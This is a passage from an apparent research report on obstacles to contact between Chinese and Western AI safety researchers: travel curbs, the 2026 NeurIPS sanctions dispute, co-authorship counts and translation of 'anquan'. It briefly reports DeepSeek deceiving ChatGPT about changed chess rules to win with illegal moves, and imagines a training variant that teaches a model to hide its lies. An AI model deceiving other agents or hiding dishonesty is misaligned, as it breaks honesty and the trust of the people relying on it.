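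Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, trace Chinese researchers' worries about the country to 2018, when actual and proposed limits on student visas left many people unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Several Chinese engineers told them that American customs officials had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

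### Chinese limits on leaving

In March 2025, soon after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, The Information reported that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key staff. This was to stop them leaving China without approval, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*. According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear whether DeepSeek's managers or the government had ordered this, or how many of the roughly 130 employees it affected. Earlier that month, The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States.

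Bloomberg reported a broader policy on 26 May 2026, citing unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Government agencies had begun to require people in advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story (The Standard, *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

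The Next Web's retelling, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, says that researchers at other companies are also handing in their passports. But it dates the DeepSeek episode to 2026, a year late, so its claim about other companies needs better support before anyone relies on it.

In late September, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that some AI and chip executives whose work bears heavily on national security now also need approval for their spouses and children to travel, according to 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. China had already limited foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, and 정 describes the new measures as extending the same restrictions to private technology firms.

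Even if these reports are all accurate, many safety researchers may still be free to travel. The reports concern founders, executives and leading engineers, and none identifies a safety researcher whom the authorities stopped. The authorities are unlikely to target a master's student at Fudan who studies jailbreaks, but much more likely to target the head of safety at a Chinese frontier lab, who also has far more unpublished knowledge to exchange with a counterpart in London.

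The published law is narrower than the reported practice. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving only if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The department must normally give the person its facts, reasons and legal basis in writing and explain how to challenge the decision. It can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

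The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) lists the technology ban alongside bans for passport fraud and for crimes abroad that harm national security. The latter two bans last six months to three years. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that the technology ban has no set length.

Song and Guan find no general system of exit approval in the regulation, and they write that the authorities may not stop people solely because of their occupation or employer. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must rest on some other rule or on informal instructions. In a passage about public officials, they also distinguish between an employer holding travel documents and a formal ban that border officers enforce. That distinction might matter in court, but an engineer whose employer holds their passport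 still can't attend a visa interview.

China's internet regulator said the new rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that the authorities can define security offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only when cases appear.

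Separate rules on outbound investment have applied since 1 July 2026. They restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging cross-border training where these relate to prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules might cover a Chinese lab's unpublished training method, though they are unlikely to cover a jailbreak paper that anyone can download. A researcher taking such a method abroad would have to judge the risk before leaving.

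*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, who expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the know-how that people pass on by working together. But the Chinese limits reportedly fall hardest on the elite, which complicates this forecast. A top DeepSeek researcher whom any American lab would hire may not be allowed to leave China, while a student who is free to leave may not get into the United States.

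### Who stayed in the United States

Most Chinese researchers already in America have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, started from an earlier sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a major machine learning conference. Of these, 100 worked or studied at American institutions in 2019 and had taken their first degree in China, which the study uses as a rough sign of origin. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

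Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors and six are finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the 41 work for seven large American technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of the ten who left for China, two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

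If these 100 people resemble the larger population of Chinese AI researchers in America, the true share who returned to China over the period could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. Even 17% would not be an exodus. The more serious limitation here is that the study covers AI researchers in general. It doesn't report how many of the 100 worked on safety, or how many of those who stayed still talk to colleagues in China.

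Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about new arrivals. Their retention figure describes people who had arrived in the United States by 2019, before the pandemic and Proclamation 10043. People of Chinese origin made up nearly half of NeurIPS 2022 authors, up from 29% in 2019. Over the same period, American institutions' share of the sampled researchers fell from 59% to 42%, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% to 28%. The 2022 survey reported that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China but gave no percentage. Sheehan and Zhuang call the evidence limited.

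The appeal of working in China may matter as much as the visa. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all had recruiting stands at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025, KrASIA reported, and a Chinese student at Princeton said they could work at the frontier in China too. The doctoral student in Texas guessed that 70% of the Chinese AI researchers around them stay in America and 30% go back. This is only one student's guess, but it concerns people finishing their degrees now, whom Carnegie's sample could not include.

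For safety research, fewer new arrivals would mean fewer people who have a former classmate at Anthropic and another at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The older generation can maintain those friendships for a while, and conferences help if organisers choose a city that both groups can enter. But a student who never leaves Beijing doesn't make these contacts, and would not be counted in studies of retention.

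### Two researchers named Yao Shunyu

Two researchers named Yao Shunyu changed jobs in 2025, and readers often confuse them. Their Chinese names differ only in the last character. Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a specialist in AI agents, went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. The other Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇), a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind.

The move to Tencent is the clearest recent example of a senior person taking frontier experience from an American lab to a Chinese one. KrASIA reported it months before the Australian Institute of International Affairs wrote, in 2026, that no high-profile move from a Western to a Chinese AI company had been publicly reported. Academics had also returned to China earlier. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left UCLA in 2020 for a well-funded institute in Beijing. According to the Australian institute, he left partly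 because his American colleagues had marginalised his ideas.

The effect of Yao's move on safety knowledge is much less clear. He made his name by getting agents to reason and use tools, not by testing them for dangerous behaviour. Someone in his position at OpenAI would probably have learned how the company runs a safety review and which results it takes seriously. Tencent has since published a system card, but no public evidence connects it to anything he learned at OpenAI. He is also now among the people covered by the reported travel limits. He may need approval to visit his old colleagues, so a move like his could bring knowledge to China once and then make further exchange harder.

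In October 2025, the other Yao explained on his personal website why he had left. He wrote that his strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements against China made up about 40% of his reasons, and that he thought most of his colleagues disagreed with the statements too. Anthropic had extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies the month before.

He took his knowledge of Anthropic to another Western lab, so his move gave researchers in China no more access to it. They may have lost a possible contact. A professor in Beijing would naturally write to Chinese staff inside American labs, since they share a language and often a university. If a company's public language makes some of those staff feel unwelcome, these ties are likely to suffer first, though one resignation can't show how common the feeling is.

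### What a person may take to a new job

Someone who moves from OpenAI to Tencent may use anything already public and their general skill and experience, such as knowing how to organise a large training run or spot a badly designed test. They may not take files with them. Confidentiality agreements at technology companies typically forbid former employees to disclose or use unpublished results, code, data and model weights. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor, so the labs depend heavily on confidentiality.

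American trade-secret law applies even without a signed agreement. It protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Failed experiments can qualify. The official commentary on the model law that most US states have adopted gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

A researcher who moves from an American lab to Shanghai may therefore be breaking the law if he tells his new colleagues that a technique for making models honest failed in his old lab's tests. But if he just shows little enthusiasm when someone proposes the technique, it would be hard to prove why. Researchers probably pass on a good deal of knowledge this way, without the evidence their new colleagues would need to check it.

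Federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. This exception does not cover warning a fellow scientist in Beijing about a dangerous result.

People leaving Chinese labs face tighter restrictions. Chinese labour law lets companies bar senior and technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years, if the company pays them during that time. Song and Guan also advise companies to review employees' plans to join an overseas competitor or take part in joint research after leaving. They list AI among the fields that need particular care, and suggest asking whether a conversation, a laptop or remote access to a server could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They recommend that companies record in writing, before a business trip, what the traveller may discuss. A safety engineer from a Chinese lab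 who follows that advice at a workshop in London will mostly discuss the lab's published work.

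## Publishing together: the NeurIPS sanctions dispute of 2026 and the record of joint papers

Chinese researchers should find it easier to publish in the United States than to travel there. A researcher in Shanghai who cannot get an American visa can still submit a paper to an American conference, where reviewers judge it without knowing who wrote it, and staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may read it. Machine learning researchers value a few yearly conferences more than most journals. NeurIPS, run by a Californian foundation, is probably the best known. For four days in March 2026, the conference's rules seemed to exclude some of China's largest AI companies.

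### The clause of 23 March 2026

The foundation released the handbook for its 2026 conference on 23 March. It explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions for the first time, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that the handbook also linked to a search tool from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). This link caused most of the trouble.

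OFAC's tool searches several lists at once, and their legal effects differ greatly. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, including providing services. Another Treasury list covers Chinese companies with military or surveillance ties, but Americans are only forbidden to trade in their shares and other securities. Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, the camera maker Hikvision and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk are on this list, so an American may still review a SenseTime employee's paper. The handbook sent authors to the search tool, which made being on either list grounds for exclusion.

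News reports confused the lists too. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, wrote that the conference had barred organisations on the SDN list, which includes about 873 Chinese entities. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's report put Huawei and SenseTime on that list, but it must be wrong about Huawei, because NeurIPS later readmitted the company by going back to the narrow SDN list. Yicai Global (2026) instead named the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology.

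The clause would have affected few safety researchers directly. Most of the key Chinese groups are at universities, and Caixin's summary mentions no Chinese university on the SDN list. But The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the ban also appeared to cover the listed companies' collaborators. If so, a Fudan student could have had a submission refused because one co-author worked at Huawei.

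The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional society for Chinese computer scientists, objected on 25 March and asked researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it unless the rule changed. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference. People outside China protested as well. Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined this time, as did Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who has no tie to a listed institution.

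The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a state-backed federation of scientific societies, responded in two statements, which is why reports date its response to either 26 or 27 March. On 26 March it condemned NeurIPS for bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. The next day it announced penalties in its *Statement* (2026). Scholars can no longer apply to CAST for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and CAST no longer accepts papers from the conference as representative achievements in applications for its projects.

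The foundation's apology also dates from 27 March, but CAST probably acted first. Yicai Global reported the penalties at 11:06 that morning, presumably Beijing time, when it was still 26 March in the United States.

In the apology, NeurIPS (2026) said that the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. It blamed miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the link with one to a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Outsiders can't check what the lawyers told the foundation, but the explanation is plausible because the foundation had little to gain from excluding Huawei, which had sponsored the conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

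The current wording is still not very helpful. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) has one line on institutional eligibility, which refers authors to "the U.S. State Department Guidelines", although the Treasury keeps the SDN list. An engineer at Hikvision who read only the handbook could not tell whether to submit.

### The earlier dispute over Huawei reviewers

Chinese computer scientists had faced a similar dispute in May 2019. The Commerce Department had just put Huawei on the Entity List, and the IEEE, an engineering society based in New York, told its editors that Huawei staff could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit their own. Reviewers see technical material before it is public, so the IEEE apparently feared that sending a manuscript to Huawei might count as an export. The CCF suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. The IEEE lifted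 the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules.

In both disputes, an American body applied a list more widely than the law required, then backed down within about a week. The 2019 restriction stopped one company's staff from reviewing, while the 2026 clause would have barred papers from many companies. More importantly, in 2026 a Chinese penalty remained in place after the American body had corrected its mistake.

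NeurIPS may not have to refuse every author on the SDN list. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. According to Caixin's timeline of the dispute, OFAC then allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing, though substantial rewriting or co-writing with a sanctioned party could still count as a prohibited service. That decision concerned countries such as Iran, so it may not extend to individual companies on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the handbook could have explained whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption.

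### What happened to submissions, money and attendance

CAST kept its penalties after the apology, as The Wire China reported on 19 April. The penalties are narrower than the word "boycott" suggests, because they cover CAST's own travel money and projects, and CAST is not China's main source of research grants. CAST also still recognises the academic influence of NeurIPS papers if Chinese learned societies evaluate them.

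Researchers may have worried more about how submitting would look politically than about the rule itself. A Chinese scientist who had been a NeurIPS area chair (a senior reviewer) told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared that others in China would consider it "politically incorrect" and that this would hurt their careers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and faced different constraints.

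There seems to be no public count of NeurIPS 2026 submissions by country, so outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese teams stayed away. In 2025 China had already overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites.

Another large conference, IJCAI, offers a rough comparison. The CCF had moved it from A to B in the conference rankings that Chinese universities use to assess and promote staff. Chinese teams still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. 雷峰网 concludes that people may overestimate the CCF's influence on where researchers submit. That follows only if authors knew about the lower rank before they submitted. The comparison is also limited because a lower rank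 is less frightening than a suspicion of disloyalty.

Attendance was a bigger problem for IJCAI. China had 669 registered participants at the August meeting in Bremen, more than any other country, but a reporter saw far fewer Chinese attendees in the halls. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the gap to visa refusals at the German consulate in Guangzhou. Having a paper accepted therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher will get to meet others at the conference.

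NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite sites in Paris and Atlanta from 9 December. Chinese researchers who cannot enter the United States can apply to go to Sydney or Paris, though they need a visa for those too. Anyone who relied on CAST for the airfare must find another sponsor. In Sydney, Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind will speak about aligning AI agents with human values, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta.

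Splitting the conference lets more people attend, but each may meet fewer people from the other country. If a researcher at an American lab goes to Atlanta and a student from Beijing goes to Sydney, they can't talk beside a poster, as they might have at a single site.

Neither the organisers nor Chinese scientists have cut ties completely. Liu Tie-Yan, the founding president of Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is one of the six invited speakers in Sydney. According to NetEase (网易), he is the first invited speaker at the main venue employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute. A Peking University professor is among the tutorial chairs. But national scientific bodies have asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. If those conferences become more competitive, Western researchers will need to follow them too.

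### How many papers have authors in both places

Co-authors exchange drafts, failed attempts and doubts for months, so joint papers are some of the best public evidence of close contact. *AI entanglements*, a report by MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, cites a database with 64,325 joint US–China publications across AI as a whole from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the next most productive pair, the United States and Britain.

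The growth has slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the number of US–China papers rose roughly fourfold over those years, but by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the smallest rise since 2010. The paper also finds that the share of machine learning papers with international authors fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States.

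Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings. She found that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and told The Wire China that the US–China share of joint papers had been declining in recent years. Her findings may be consistent with the small rise Stanford found in 2021, because the databases differ and a share can fall while the number of papers rises.

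A fall in the share of Chinese papers written with Americans is weak evidence that people have stopped working together, because the share can fall simply when Chinese output grows. If researchers in China publish 100 papers in one year, ten of them with Americans, and 200 papers five years later, again ten with Americans, the joint share halves although the amount of joint work is the same. Chinese output has grown very fast. Authors in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher of computer science, put out in 2025, double the figure for 2020.

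Ren Mengye of New York University, the communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. This is one professor's impression, and the counts show many joint papers. But most of the counts end several years ago, so collaboration may have fallen sharply since then.

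MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 that had at least one author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. About 47% had British partners and 12% had German ones. The yearly number more than doubled between 2017 and 2021. By 2021, joint papers with China made up about 10% of Europe's AI papers and 21% of Britain's.

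Joint papers made up about 8% of China's English-language AI papers and a smaller share of its total output. Roughly 80% of Chinese papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, and most of those had no foreign authors.

A joint paper does not always come from two separate research groups. MERICS suspects that many of the authors at European institutions are Chinese nationals studying or doing research there. If a Tsinghua graduate moves to Leeds and finishes a paper with her old supervisor, it counts as a British–Chinese paper. She may pass on a lot of knowledge, but the connection depends on her being able to travel. About 44% of the papers in the dataset involved a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties to, which gives European governments a reason to tighten their rules.

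A Chinese researcher who loses an American partner may have fewer places to find a new one. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) uses articles from the open database OpenAlex to map significant collaborations between countries. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had such collaborations with 46 countries, while China had them with 17, mainly its neighbours and allies.

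### The missing count for AI safety

None of these studies separates AI safety from the rest of AI, and there seems to be no good count of joint safety papers. The closest is in *Whose fairness?* (2026), which studies research on bias in AI systems. Its sample has 389 papers with an American author, and 13 of those also have a Chinese author. The sample has 29 US–UK papers, 17 US–Canada papers and 14 US–Germany papers.

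In AI generally, US–China papers outnumbered US–UK papers by almost three to one, but in bias research US–UK papers outnumbered US–China papers by more than two to one. If safety research resembles bias research, Chinese safety researchers work with Americans much less than other Chinese AI researchers do. However, the two counts come from different databases and cover different periods. Bias research also often deals with American law and racial categories, which gives Chinese researchers less reason to take part than they would have in, for example, a study of how models deceive their users.

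A proper count of joint papers would start with a defined set of safety papers, including preprints. Concordia AI's dataset, with nearly 700 papers a year at the April 2026 rate, could supply the Chinese papers. Researchers would record where each author worked at the time and separate real partnerships from papers that look joint only because one author has two affiliations. They would also need to mark co-authors employed by frontier labs, because Tsinghua and Stanford professors may write a paper together without either learning anything about Anthropic's unpublished results.

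Interpreting these numbers requires the same count for comparable Western universities. With 700 papers in each group, for example, 35 Western papers (5%) and 7 Chinese papers (1%) might have a co-author at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gap, which would favour the lower-tier hypothesis. Similar percentages would favour the ordinary-outsider hypothesis. Counting co-authors at Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek in the same papers would help test whether Chinese researchers are insiders at home.

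### Who cites whom

Citations are a rough sign of whether researchers read each other's work, even when they have never met. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers science in general, finds that Chinese and American researchers both strongly prefer to cite work from their own country. American researchers show almost no inclination to cite Chinese work, while Chinese researchers are far more inclined to cite American work.

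*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines how this changed as tensions between the two governments rose. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in a group exposed to the tensions with changes in a less exposed group. Scientists in China cited American research less often, while American citations of Chinese work stayed about the same on average. Ethnically Chinese students also became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, which may mean fewer joint papers later, since former students often keep writing with their supervisors.

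In AI, better American work on average could explain only part of the imbalance. At ICLR in 2026, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and 30% on the 4% of papers chosen for talks, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). American institutions accounted for roughly 30% on posters and 40% on talks. Americans lead among the papers chosen for talks, but not by enough to justify ignoring Chinese research.

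Neither citation study covers AI safety separately. If the general pattern holds in that field, Chinese researchers will know the public work of Western labs well, while the labs overlook useful Chinese results. That would limit Chinese researchers' influence on the labs even if they could publish anywhere.

### What a paper leaves out

Formal publication is slow. According to NeurIPS, authors had to submit full papers for the 2026 conference by 6 May and heard the decision on 24 September. The conference opens seven months after the deadline. Many authors avoid this wait by posting a preprint, which NeurIPS allows, and readers in Shanghai and California can then see it on the same day. Preprints don't shorten the earlier delay, while a lab runs its experiments and decides whether to publish.

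Reviewers see papers early, but NeurIPS forbids them to share a submission or to use its ideas, code or results in their own work until these become public. A Chinese reviewer who follows the rules therefore cannot share an American lab's unpublished method with colleagues.

A good paper includes a method, the main results and often enough code to reproduce them. Suppose a lab publishes a training technique that reduces how often a model lies about its work from 20% to 5%. A group in Shanghai could try it on a Chinese open-weight model within weeks. But the paper might leave out the six variants that failed, including one that taught the model to hide its lies better. A co-author at the lab could have warned the group about that variant in a five-minute call.

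NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but according to its handbook the bar is high, and a paper's main contribution must be an understanding of the result. A lab that drops a technique after three disappointing weeks often doesn't know why the technique failed. Positive results also need some caution, because some published experiments on closed models relied on shadow APIs.

MERICS points out that export controls cannot stop the ideas in a published study from spreading, because anyone in China can read it. It adds that partners may also pass on important knowledge while they do the research together. A professor in Leeds who only reads the lab's paper also misses the failed variants, but she is probably more likely than a professor in Shanghai to have a former student at the lab whom she can ask.

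## Language: one word for safety and security, and who translates for whom

Even when researchers in China and the West talk directly, they may mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, "safety" roughly means preventing harm that an AI system might do, and "security" means protecting the system from attackers. A translator working from Chinese into English has to choose one of these words, even if the author left the difference open.

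### One standard, several English versions

That choice changed the English title of a Chinese national standard for chatbots and other generative AI, in force since 1 November 2025. Its Chinese authors gave it an English title that begins "Basic security requirements", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" in its translation. CSET explains in a translator's note to its *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) that the Chinese word can mean either, and that the standard mainly discusses preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

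The standard suggests, for example, that developers use "safety annotation data to conduct safety fine-tuning", which means extra training on examples that people have labelled. The labels should cover 31 risks that the standard lists in an appendix. The list opens with violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image, and also includes terrorism, discrimination, breaches of copyright and privacy, and badly wrong answers. None of the 31 is about a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control. Most Western researchers who read "safety fine-tuning" would picture examples that teach a model not to help build a bomb. If CSET had written "security fine-tuning", they would probably picture training against hackers' tricks.

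Neither "safety" nor "security" would lead an English reader to expect that list. A chatbot that accurately explains how Taiwan became a democracy has neither malfunctioned nor been attacked. But a set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity", according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. When Colville asked a Zhipu AI model about this, the answer was that Taiwan had no democratisation process. CSET had also used "safety" in its 2024 translation of an earlier version of the rules, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In the introduction, CSET warned that some of the risks were specific to China's censored internet.

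Colville argued in July 2025 that Western observers were imagining a consensus with China on AI safety. One of them was Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese policymakers have begun to use *anquan* for existential risks too. His colleague Scott Singer had found strong similarities between Western safety commitments and those that 17 Chinese developers signed in December 2024. Colville's best evidence is that ten of the 17 also had input into the standard, so they certainly knew the political meaning of *anquan*. But they may have had other meanings in mind as well, since every company has to meet the government's content rules to launch a chatbot legally in China, whatever else it means by safety. The committee behind the standard also published an "AI Safety Governance Framework" in 2024, which includes frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety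 in China. Readers can only find out what Chinese authors mean by the word by checking which risks they list.

Other translators chose differently. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* keeps "security risks" to match the official title, but notes that some of the risks are closer to safety. The ChinAI newsletter writes "safety/security", which is accurate but clumsy. CSET switches between the two words from clause to clause, using "security" for code audits and for separating training computers from those that serve users. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), it also translated the draft of a related standard on training data as "Safety Specifications", but six months later it called the final version "Security Specifications", so an English reader could easily take them for two different standards.

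The word *anquan* also connects AI to subjects that English speakers keep apart. In February 2025 China's Politburo held a study session on making the country safer. AI Safety in China reported that President Xi Jinping treated AI safety as part of national security, and that the session put AI risks under public security, next to production safety. The Chinese terms for AI safety, national security, public security and production safety all contain *anquan*.

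### What each side misses

Chinese AI safety researchers mostly read and publish in English. Officials and policy researchers also follow work in English. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, found this when he translated a report from the state research institute CAICT. Its four authors, two of them apparently from ministries, cited a German paper on jailbreaks, an international list of ten critical weaknesses in language models, and Stanford's AI Index.

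Some details do get lost in translation. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding describes a passage about a game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. The CAICT report calls the game Chinese chess, which Ding thinks is an error because an English-language YouTube channel had covered the match as ordinary chess. The Chinese names of the two games differ by only two characters.

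Chinese researchers can follow English papers more easily than English conversation. People who work on AI safety in English often discuss half-finished ideas on X, on forums such as LessWrong, in podcasts and over dinner. China blocks X, but many researchers get round the block. Spoken English is a harder problem. Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, had often missed a whole sentence while trying to remember what one word meant, and so asked native speakers to avoid uncommon words.

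Fluency may also affect who gets a mentor or an internship. In the comments on Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), a Czech organiser complained that people unconsciously take sophisticated English as a sign of intelligence. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. Such a bias would hurt applicants from Prague or São Paulo as well as Beijing, as the ordinary-outsider hypothesis predicts.

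Few Western safety researchers read Chinese, so they miss much more of what is published in China than Chinese researchers miss of Western work. According to 80,000 Hours, Ding has noted that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western AI coverage, while English readers don't get the same for Chinese coverage. For example, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that very advanced AI could bring loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. A Western scientist planning joint work on loss of control would want to know that. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the report in English, but a scientist who didn't subscribe would probably never have heard of it.

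Online discussion is even harder to find. In March 2026 China's Ministry of State Security published guidance on OpenClaw, an AI agent with a lobster as its mascot, under the title "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". AI Safety in China reported that the phrase got more than a million views on the social network RedNote. Someone searching in English for Chinese views on agent safety would be unlikely to try terms about lobsters.

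### The argument against hurrying into Chinese

Benjamin Todd, whose post drew the Czech complaint, co-founded 80,000 Hours and had lived in China for almost a year. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that gave rise to much of the early AI safety field. Todd thought its members should wait before translating their ideas, and wait longest with languages such as Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

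His main worry was that first impressions are hard to change. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mostly about earning money to give away, years after it had begun to say otherwise. In China a bad start could also bring censorship. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice and sounded foreign and like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, was very close to 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. The English books were also out of date, so translators would be spreading views the movement had already dropped.

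Todd suggested first talking to a small number of people with the right expertise. Once there were about 100 of them, they could write new material and test it on each other before publishing. They might quote Mozi, a Chinese philosopher who wrote about universal concern around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

David Moss replied that most of this was an argument against mass publicity, not translation. He said small groups needed something to read, and if they wrote their own texts, they might drift further from the original ideas than a slightly dated translation would. A member of the German-speaking movement backed Todd, saying that two introductory books had appeared in German while most advanced material stayed in English, and that the public still thought the movement was only about donations.

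Wang broadly agreed with Todd too, but thought a few core texts translated by professionals could help. Wang acknowledged, however, that the most likely recruits were elite students and urban professionals, who could read English anyway. Wang also saw a danger in personal outreach, because missionary friends had said about ten years earlier that Chinese police watched their meetings closely and kept them to fewer than 20 people.

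Todd later wrote that he had become more favourable to expansion, though he still wanted a capable team of native speakers to come first. He believed the post had had some influence. If so, it probably made little difference to senior scientists, who were already reading the English books. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who advised the government on AI strategy, published an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that drew on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Students with weaker English and no foreign contacts had more to lose from a policy of personal introductions.

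Translators did bring several important books into Chinese, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and, with help from specialist advisers, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Huang and the chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*. In a later post, *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn welcomed the translations of Russell and Ord but still advised against broad publicity. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was looking for bilingual people to translate web material on AI safety into languages other than English, according to the EA Forum's *Translation* page.

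### Courses and reading groups

Books could interest people in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but did not train them to work on it. One reply to jskatt's *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* (2022) argued that translating an introductory alignment course was a much higher priority than translating material on effective altruism. A Mandarin speaker who had decided to work on AI safety would find very few structured ways to learn.

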